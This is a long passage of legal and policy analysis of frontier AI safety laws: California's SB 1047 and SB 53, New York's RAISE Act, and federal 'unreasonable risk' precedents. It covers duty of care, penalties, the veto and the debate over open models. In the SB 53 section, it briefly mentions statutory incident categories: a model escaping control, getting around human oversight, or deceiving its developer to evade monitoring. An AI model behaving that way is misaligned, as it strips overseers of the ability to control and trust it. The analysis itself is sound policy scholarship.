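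All four factors concern the developer's process, and none mentions the quantities in Hand's formula. The list was not exclusive, so a court could still have weighed those quantities, as it would in any negligence case, and could also have considered the model's usefulness. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it can consider benefits to people other than the developer, which stricter forms of liability may suppress.

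### Comparison with rivals and *The T.J. Hooper*

The comparison with other developers raises the old question in negligence law of whether a company can defend itself by showing that it did what everyone else in its industry did. The leading American case, *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), concerned two tugs towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day and lost two barges off the New Jersey coast. The trial judge held the tugs unseaworthy because the only radio receivers aboard were private sets that did not work. With working receivers, the tugs could have heard a forecast of worsening winds and taken shelter.

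The tug owner appealed. Few companies supplied their tugs with radios at the time, and only one line did so as a general practice. *The T.J. Hooper*, Whitney's abridgment for economics students, reproduces Hand's answer. Hand wrote that what most people do is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that courts ultimately decide what is required, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

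The decision was narrower than that sentence. Hand added that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. He reasoned that when some in a business have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack". He also noted that a suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable.

Precautions varied among frontier AI developers in 2024, much as they had among tug owners in 1928. Anthropic (2024), in a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, reported that it, Google and OpenAI had adopted frameworks similar to the protocols in the bill, while some other companies had none and others were vague about theirs. A court following *The T.J. Hooper* could have treated the most careful developer's precautions as evidence that the others took too little care. The standard could then rise as soon as one company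 adopted a cheap and effective safeguard. This goes further than ALARP, under which the regulator would first have to recognize the safeguard as good practice. But an expensive or unproven safeguard would be much weaker evidence than a cheap radio. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that the law would not expect a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice.

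The comparison could also have lowered the standard. Very few companies build comparably powerful models. If they all dropped a costly test, their protocols would still be "comparable" to one another, and a jury that had seen no better example might accept them as reasonable. *The T.J. Hooper* lets a jury find a whole industry's practice unreasonable, but someone has to persuade the jury to do so, probably with expert witnesses who may work for that industry. A developer well ahead of its rivals might have no comparable company to be measured against.

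Choi suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers. Professionals meet that standard if they follow an established practice, even one that most of their colleagues reject. Choi thinks this suits a field whose practices are still changing and whose experts disagree. The California bill instead took the ordinary negligence approach, under which industry practice is only evidence of reasonable care. That seems the better choice for catastrophic risks, because the public cannot opt out of the consequences of a developer's minority view about biological weapons, whereas a patient can usually look for a doctor from another school of thought.

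### Audits, statements and incident reports

From January 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with all these duties. The auditor would have had to identify any violations, recommend improvements and assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The developer would then have had to publish the report with limited redactions and show the attorney general the full version on request. The bill did not require developers to adopt the recommendations.

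An auditor could easily check whether a company had followed its protocol, but whether the protocol amounted to reasonable care was a legal judgment that no court had made for a frontier model. The Government Operations Agency did not have to issue binding audit rules until January 2027, a year after the audits were due to begin.

Each year the developer also had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first was due within 30 days of a model's first use or release. The signing officer had to assess what critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and how likely it was that following the protocol would not prevent them. An officer who honestly reported a large remaining risk would have given the state evidence that the company was violating the ban on unreasonable risk, so company lawyers would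 have pressed for a reassuring statement.

Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These were events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model, a critical failure of the controls on it, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

### Penalties and injunctions

After the August amendments, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so a violation that injured one person would have been enough.

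The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for each later one. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, that gives:

- first violation: 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million
- each later violation: 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million

The calculation used average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company could not lower the figure by owning its chips. It left out salaries, data and research, which can add a great deal to a model's actual cost.

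These sums are small next to the harms the bill addressed. A $20 million penalty is 4% of $500 million, the amount of damage at which a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted as a critical harm. If reasonable care required a $30 million safeguard, a developer that considered only the first penalty would save $10 million by leaving out the safeguard, even if it was sure to be caught. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which would have mattered far more after a catastrophe. The bill also voided contracts that shifted liability to customers, and it let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying.

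Injunctions, which did not depend on that condition, were the state's main way to act early. The attorney general could, for example, ask a judge to order a developer to stop offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Calvin notes, however, that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Mass deaths are irreparable, but the state would have had difficulty showing that a particular model threatened them, using evidence that came largely from the developer.

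### Vagueness, open models and misuse by others

Critics argued that nobody could know in advance what the bill required. Fathom describes a juror who must decide whether an AI company chose its tests and safeguards reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was young and messy. By then the technology will have changed so much that companies may learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Choi adds that "reasonable" works poorly as a standard where experts are deeply divided, and that long efforts to define reasonable software development have failed. But Choi sees some grounds for optimism about AI, because there are few leading developers and they use similar methods.

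Supporters answered that the standard was neither new nor impossible to meet. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor who at first found the bill "chillingly vague", changed his mind after reading it. His *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real* argues that a duty of reasonable care does not require a guarantee that no harm will occur. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that no developer would have to "prove" anything or prevent every harm. This is a good reply for reasonable care, since developers already face that uncertainty in ordinary lawsuits and the four considerations would have reduced it a little. It does not help with the ban on unreasonable risk, which had no list of considerations and few precedents in tort law treating it as a separate rule.

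People who publish or use open-weight models had a different complaint. The developer of such a model releases its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify a copy. The developer cannot shut those copies down, and users can remove the safeguards. The drafters limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The $10 million threshold also exempted people who spent less than that on fine-tuning an open model. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee had told the open-source community that it could "rest easy" because the models it downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

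The protections described in these replies helped users more than the original developer. The developer's tests had to consider what people might do to the model after release, including removing its safeguards, and the ban on unreasonable risk still applied. A model that was acceptably safe behind a company's own filters might have been unlawful to publish openly. The bill therefore affected open release, though supporters could reasonably defend that result because a stolen or published copy of a dangerous model is just as dangerous as the original.

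The bill extended several duties to "derivatives" of a model, but its definition covered smaller fine-tuning projects only if they cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy that someone had cheaply fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, which is an obvious way to misuse an open model. This was probably a drafting mistake. The state could still have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

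The objection about misuse also applied to closed models. Werbach reports that the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is a property of deployed systems, not of the models inside them, so precautions by model developers have limited effect. The same model can help a hospital or a criminal. Werbach accepts this, but replies that a safeguard can be useful even if a sophisticated attacker can get around it, and that the state can supervise a few rich developers more easily than countless users around the world.

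The bill also did not hold developers responsible for crimes that their models had not materially enabled, or for instructions that anyone could find online. Calvin gives a contrasting example, in which a model does the expert work of combining obscure virology papers into a plan for a weapon. The developer could be responsible even though each paper might be public, because an ordinary person could not have combined them. That seems a sensible distinction, though in a real case it would have been difficult to decide what an ordinary person could have done without the model.

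### Anthropic's letter of August 21

A week after legislators adopted many of the changes Anthropic had requested in July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and the company's own version. He wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

In the letter, Anthropic welcomed the requirement to publish protocols and be honest about them, because nothing then prevented a company from misleading the public about its safety tests. It also saw the duty of care as a benefit, for much the same reasons as in July. It expected the bill to push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk.

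Anthropic's main remaining worry was who would interpret reasonable care before any harm had occurred. The bill required auditors to assess compliance with all its provisions, including the reasonable care provision, under rules written by a state agency. Anthropic believed this would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but was concerned that the wording was ambiguous. It also called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". These objections are milder than those in its July letter, and the requirement to show a threat of irreparable injury partly addresses the concern about injunctions. The concern about auditors was better founded, since they would have to assess a legal standard whose meaning for AI nobody had settled.

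Amodei also warned against relying on transparency alone, because companies could announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. He argued that the law should add "harder incentives", perhaps through liability or insurance. Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The governor vetoed it on September 29.

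Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

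In his veto message, Newsom did not mention reasonable care, unreasonable risk, penalties or injunctions. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that there must be "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He also accepted that a California-only law might be justified. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, observed that he did not deny in the message that the bill was a serious attempt at mandatory governance.

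Newsom's veto therefore did not explicitly reject the duty of care. His complaint about stringent standards comes closest, but it concerns where those standards applied. A duty of reasonable care would have met some of that complaint because it demands little where little can go wrong, though a developer would still have needed a protocol and an audit even if most uses of its model were harmless. His point about smaller models supports covering more developers rather than asking less of them. His test of sensitive data and critical decisions suits problems such as biased hiring software better than the catastrophes in the bill, since someone planning a biological attack could use an ordinary chatbot.

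But Newsom did not have to list every reason for the veto in his message, and several of the companies that had lobbied against the bill disliked its liability provisions. His silence about the standard of care shows only that he chose not to make it his public objection. When he announced the veto, he said he was working on the issue with researchers and industry leaders, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had been a prominent opponent of the bill.

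## New York's RAISE Act as passed in 2025: a ban on unreasonable risk

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, according to Plural Policy's bill record, *S 6953* (2025). State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it. The bill contained a ban on unreasonable risk much like SB 1047's, but no duty of reasonable care. New York replaced this text in March 2026, and no court ever interpreted the ban.

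### Safeguards and the ban on deployment

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power for training such models. Its definition of a frontier model also included some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or on its outputs. In *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores explained that without this clause the bill would miss companies that worked the way the Chinese developer DeepSeek had.

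Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, keep detailed records of its tests, and "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The next subdivision prohibited deployment "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deploying included using the model inside the company for anything except training, evaluation or complying with the law.

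As under SB 1047, a developer could meet the first duty and still violate the ban if its model remained too dangerous even with the best available safeguards.

The phrase "reasonable care" does not appear in the bill. The word "reasonable" mostly describes the protections a protocol had to contain. SB 1047 gave courts four considerations for judging a developer's care and required a state agency to issue guidance, but the New York bill did neither. Its ban was a single sentence in which "critical harm" was the only defined standard.

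### Critical harm and other people's crimes

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to money or property. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

This definition did not cover an attack in which a hacker used a model as a tool to shut down a power grid, whatever the damage, although SB 1047 had covered attacks on critical infrastructure. Bores said on the podcast that the bill did not require developers to consider cyber risks because "maybe that ship has sailed". But he later listed billion-dollar cyberattacks among the dangers that justified the bill in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, although the bill would have covered only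 those that a model carried out more or less by itself.

The bill also limited a developer's responsibility for harm inflicted by someone else. Such harm counted only if all of these conditions held:

- the developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in bringing it about
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols

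Under an earlier New York State Senate print, the only test was whether the developer made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The change matters because nearly every attack with a biological or nuclear weapon involves a human attacker.

Read literally, the new conditions would have removed much of the ban's force against misuse. Suppose a developer believes there is a 1% chance that a terrorist will use its model to make a pathogen. That risk is alarming, but the attack is hardly a "probable consequence" of releasing the model. A court might avoid this result by reading "probable" loosely, to mean the kind of misuse that people would expect. Under the last condition, a developer that had already installed the best known safeguards could also argue that no reasonable design or security measure would have prevented the attack. Withholding the model would have prevented it, but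 the bill did not list that among the measures to consider. The attorney general would have to argue that a sound safety protocol includes a rule against releasing such a model.

None of this would help a developer whose model committed a crime autonomously, since there would usually be no intervening human. The ban was therefore stricter on loss of control than on misuse. The sponsors may not have intended this, given how often they cited bioweapons.

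### Penalties before harm

New York's attorney general could seek a civil penalty based on the severity of the violation, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The penalty could apply even if nobody had been hurt, whereas California's SB 1047, as amended, allowed such penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, for example to stop a developer from offering a model. The RAISE Act gave private citizens no right to sue.

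The caps did not grow with the size of the model. For a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train one, the maximum first penalty would be:

- under SB 1047: 10% × $1 billion = $100 million
- under the RAISE Act: $10 million, or 1% of the training cost

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, doubted that a large company would care much about a $30 million fine, and asked whether the bill could simply require a plan and do less to enforce what was reasonable. Bores replied that the bill already reflected many compromises, and that the law would still need some standard for what a plan must contain. The power to seek an injunction was probably the bill's main threat, because an injunction against a flagship model would cost its developer far more than the fine.

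### "Unreasonable risk" in federal law

The phrase "unreasonable risk" also appears in several federal statutes. Federal decisions interpreting those statutes would not have bound a New York judge applying the ban, but they are the most developed body of law on what the phrase means.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals that present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Congress did not define the phrase, but a House committee said it involved balancing the probability and severity of harm against the benefits society would lose through regulation. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA used the statute to ban almost all products containing asbestos, which causes cancer.

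Manufacturers challenged the ban, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of it. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but objected that EPA had compared a ban mainly with doing nothing and had not properly examined measures in between, although the statute required the "least burdensome" adequate restriction. They also found that EPA had given too little consideration to the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well. The court calculated that for some products the ban would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over thirteen years, fewer than the number of people it expected to die from swallowing toothpicks in that time. That came to roughly $30 million to $40 million per life saved.

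The court also quoted a 1977 decision about bicycle safety rules, in which other federal judges held that "unreasonable" requires "a balancing test like that familiar in tort law". Those judges weighed the severity of an injury, multiplied by its likelihood, against the burden regulation places on manufacturers and consumers. This applies Hand's formula to a product rule instead of to one defendant's conduct.

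EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the statute for decades, and many people blamed the asbestos decision. In 2016 Congress rewrote the law. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". EPA considers costs and benefits at the next stage, when it chooses how to address the risk, and it can exempt critical uses that have no safer alternative. In 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the United States.

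The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 calls for more balancing. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopts a safety standard, it must find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. It must also consider the public's need for the product and the rule's effect on the product's usefulness, cost and availability. The Act's reporting requirement is closer to the New York ban, because companies must apply the phrase "unreasonable risk" to their own products. A manufacturer must report a product to the Commission if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under the Commission's regulations, the company should consider how useful the product is, how many people are exposed to the hazard, how severe and likely an injury would be, and whether a safer design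 is feasible.

Federal motor vehicle law, which dates from 1966, defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury in them. Courts have sometimes applied this standard without calculating the risk in much detail. In 1977, a federal appeals court considered a carburetor fault in General Motors cars that could cause engine fires. The company pointed out that few people had been hurt, but the court held that a defect is a safety defect if it can cause something as dangerous as a sudden engine fire and more fires are certain to occur.

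Under these statutes, judges usually read "unreasonable risk" as a comparison of risks with benefits, unless legislators tell them otherwise. The carburetor case suggests that judges may do less weighing when the hazard is severe and the product would work just as well without it. AI is a harder case because the biological knowledge that makes a model useful to a vaccine researcher may also make it dangerous.

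### Negligence, cost-benefit or strict liability?

Labenz asked Bores how a developer could know whether it was complying. Bores gave what he called the "short totally unsatisfying answer" that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do. On this view the ban is a negligence rule that lets the state sue earlier. The limits on responsibility for other people's crimes support this reading because they rely on foreseeability and reasonable prevention, which are standard negligence ideas. But the ban does not mention care. Like SB 1047's ban, it would also add almost nothing to the neighboring duties if careful safeguards were enough to satisfy it. A negligence reading therefore makes sense only if releasing the model can be careless no matter how good the safeguards are.

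A court that followed the older federal cases would weigh the model's risks against its benefits. The difficulty is that very small probabilities of very large disasters can look cheap. Labenz gave the example of a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID, which he put at 10 million deaths:

10,000,000 deaths × 1/100,000 = 100 expected deaths

If a court valued each life at $10 million, a little below the figures federal agencies now use, that risk would cost $1 billion. A leading model could easily bring benefits worth more than that, so on a simple calculation the developer could release it. Many people would find this unacceptable, particularly because the developer's customers get much of the benefit while everyone bears the risk. Labenz's point was that nobody can offer assurance to that many decimal places. A developer that estimated the risk at 1 in 100,000 could be wrong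 by a factor of a thousand, and the cost would then be $1 trillion.

A court could instead have followed the 2016 chemicals law and judged the risk without considering benefits. That would have been harsher in New York than it is at the federal level, because EPA can respond to an unreasonable risk with a warning label or a limited exemption, whereas the RAISE Act provided only for a ban on deployment. But Congress had to exclude costs explicitly in the chemicals law, and New York's legislature included no such exclusion, so a court would probably have considered benefits.

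The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, instead listed the ban under the heading "Strict Liability" in Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The comparison did not argue for that label, but noted that the bill offered no affirmative defense or safe harbor. The ban did not work like strict liability in tort law, which makes even careful companies pay for harm. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe would not have violated the ban if the risk had been reasonable, and victims could not use the bill to claim damages. The comparison also described the limits on harm by third parties as "heightened thresholds for liability", which is nearly the opposite of strict liability.

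The label is accurate in a narrower sense, because the attorney general apparently did not have to prove that the developer was careless or even knew of the risk. The legislature prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false statements about their safety documents, but left that word out of the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Under the bill's text, the ban applied whether or not a developer had itself found the risk unreasonable, but several descriptions of the bill said otherwise. In his op-ed, Bores described a ban on models that companies' "own tests find" would pose an unreasonable risk. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described it similarly, and MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) limited it to risks that "the developer determines" are unreasonable. Such a limit would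 have let a developer avoid the ban by testing badly, and Ramakrishnan worries that tort law creates the same incentive. Even without the limit, a developer's tests would have been the main evidence in most cases.

The text therefore best supports a test that weighs risks against benefits, without requiring the attorney general to show that the developer was careless or knew of the danger. For misuse by other people, the additional conditions would have brought the result much closer to ordinary negligence.

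### Who would decide

Under the federal statutes, an expert agency usually decides what is unreasonable after publishing its reasoning and inviting comments, and judges then review that decision. New York's bill had no such agency process, so the developer would decide first, before deployment. If the attorney general disagreed, they could sue and would have to prove the violation, and a court would decide.

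Ranjit Singh, of the research institute Data & Society, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". That interpretation would affect which cases the state brought, but it would not bind a court. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* suggests that later regulation or litigation would have to settle what "unreasonable risk" means. The June text gave no agency power to write regulations on the term, so litigation would have to settle its meaning. The state's homeland security division would receive protocols and incident reports, but it could not approve a model or set an acceptable level of risk.

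Bores acknowledged to Labenz that companies would largely "grade their own homework", because they know the technology and a detailed rule would be obsolete within months. The reasonableness standard was there to catch bad faith. A company whose plan said it did not care about safety would be clearly unreasonable. That example is too easy to help much with the likely dispute, which would involve a company with a serious plan, ambiguous test results and a competitor about to launch.

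### The sponsors' case

The sponsors' main argument was that a legal minimum protects companies that want to be careful from less careful competitors. In an example from Bores, one company spends six months on safety testing while its rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts testing to three months for its next model, then to two, then to one.

This argument supports having some legal minimum more than it supports this particular one. If nobody can say in advance how much testing the law requires, a company that tests for three months may decide that three months is reasonable. An unclear standard can still slow a race if companies fear violating it, but that fear would have to come from a $10 million penalty and the chance of an injunction.

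Bores also compared the bill to New York's data security law, which requires businesses to maintain "reasonable" safeguards for personal information. The attorney general has won cases under that law, and the finance industry has not left the state. The comparison answers the claim that the word "reasonable" is unworkable, but it does not fully support the ban. The data security law lists examples of the safeguards it requires, such as training employees and assessing risks in software design. Data breaches are also common, so the state and companies have many cases to learn from, whereas a catastrophe caused with AI would be rare and perhaps the first of its kind.

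The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cites OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation defended a substantive standard over disclosure alone. It argued that under a pure disclosure law, a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks, or drop a promise by publishing a new policy. The RAISE Act would have given the state some recourse against such a company. This seems right, and it is the strongest reason to include even a vague standard, since a court may struggle with close cases but still recognize an indefensible one.

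### Objections from developers and investors

Five days after the bill passed, the trade association NetChoice asked Governor Hochul to veto it. Hedger (2025), in *NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, called the bill's standards "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with endless uses, and argued that developers cannot foresee every misuse. The bill did not require them to, since a third party's crime counted only if it was reasonably foreseeable. The complaint about ambiguity is harder to answer, because the bill did not specify whether, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a critical harm was acceptable.

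Hedger also argued that the law does not blame a carmaker when a driver speeds. But federal law requires carmakers to protect the public from unreasonable risks in the design of their cars. The letter's First Amendment objection, that the bill compelled companies to speak about potential harms, applied to the published protocol, not the ban.

Other groups objected to any regulation before harm occurs. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported that a coalition letter criticized a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". The letter, published by R Street Institute as *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), recommended industry best practices, safety research and enforcement of existing laws against misuse. Existing laws can punish a terrorist after an attack, but that is little comfort if the attack has killed thousands of people,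 and the threat of punishment will not deter someone willing to die in it.

Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as health care decisions. Its president, Julie Samuels, told WRVO (*NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI*, 2025) that the bill could discourage responsible development in the state. Rules for particular uses work well for hospitals and banks, which regulators can inspect, but they would do little to stop a person building a weapon in secret. The AI developer may be the only company able to stop that person.

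Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, made a more careful version of this argument in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*. He objected that the bill gave no criteria for "appropriate" safeguards and put every duty on the original developer, although companies that modify a model or build products with it can add risks. Ebers accepted that developers should have some basic obligations, such as testing their models by trying to make them misbehave. Legislators could have met much of this criticism by listing factors for courts to consider, as California's had, and by adding some duties for companies that modify a model.

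Open-model developers had the most at stake. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents them, warned that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on large open models, because developers cannot control how people use the models after downloading them. It also called reasonable foreseeability an "untested" concept. Courts have applied it in negligence cases for generations, but not yet to open AI models. Bores answered on The Cognitive Revolution that the bill treated open and closed models alike, and asked whether anyone thinks that a model able to produce powerful bioweapons should be available for anyone to download. He added that he did not think any existing product reached the bill's threshold.

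His answer is persuasive for models that dangerous, but applying the same rule to open and closed models would have affected them differently. The developer of a closed model can add a filter when it discovers a problem. For an open model, the attorney general could argue that keeping the weights private was the security measure that would have prevented the harm. Labenz thought that a company such as Meta might have to withhold a future model because it could not show that the risk was reasonable. The AI Alliance was right that the burden would fall more heavily on its members, but wrong to call the bill a ban on large open models in general.

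Investors campaigned against the bill as a threat to startups. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth over $250,000 in New York in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against this and other bills. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also mentioned a risk to "smaller companies", according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, although Anthropic had taken no official position.

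The usual reply was that a company spending $100 million on computing power is not small. That answers most of the objection, but the threshold depended on spending, not revenue. It could therefore have covered a well-funded startup with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Such a startup would have had fewer lawyers than Google to help it decide what "unreasonable" meant, but a dangerous model from a startup could kill as many people as one from a large company.

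## California SB 53: publish a safety framework and follow it

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, while the New York bill awaited Governor Hochul's decision. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but lets the developer decide how much risk is too much. It includes neither a duty of care nor a ban on dangerous models. The design resembles the one Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 in July 2024.

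### The working group's report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislators may write ineffective precautions into law if they act too early, or leave the public unprotected if they wait. Companies have most of the technical expertise. The state therefore lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and checks what they report. Legislators can use that evidence to write better rules later.

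SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that drew on the working group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed more, including capability thresholds and annual independent audits. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. They would have provided much of the bill's verification, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

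### What a developer must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded startup with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, would therefore have only the lighter duties, however dangerous its model.

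A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
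4. reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
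10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around human oversight

The second, third and fourth items cover the question a court would have answered under SB 1047 or New York's 2025 bill, but here the developer picks the threshold, the mitigations and the meaning of "adequate". In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A developer that never used outside testers could apparently meet the requirement on outside testing by saying so.

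The legislature did decide which dangers the framework must address: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or, with "no meaningful human oversight", committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. A cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model step by step falls outside the definition, as in New York's 2025 bill. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its chatbot's weapons advice because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

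Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model.

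SB 53 doesn't require good results. A developer could report that a model had crossed its highest risk threshold and release the model the same day, if the developer's framework allowed it.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

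### What a developer must report to the state

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and no minimum standard applies to them, it has a reason to assess less. SB 53 limits this problem slightly by requiring the developer to describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and then to do what it described.

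All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
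- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

If a foreign intelligence service stole a dangerous model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading until someone was hurt. The report can be very short. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and whether it involved internal use.

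### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The exception covers only statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an executive who sincerely called a model safe after glancing at one test result might still have put the company in violation. SB 53 therefore applies a reasonableness standard to what developers claim about catastrophic risk, but not to creating that risk.

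Developers may not punish certain employees for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation or about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. California's legislators were evidently willing to reverse the burden of proof for personnel decisions, but not for safety.

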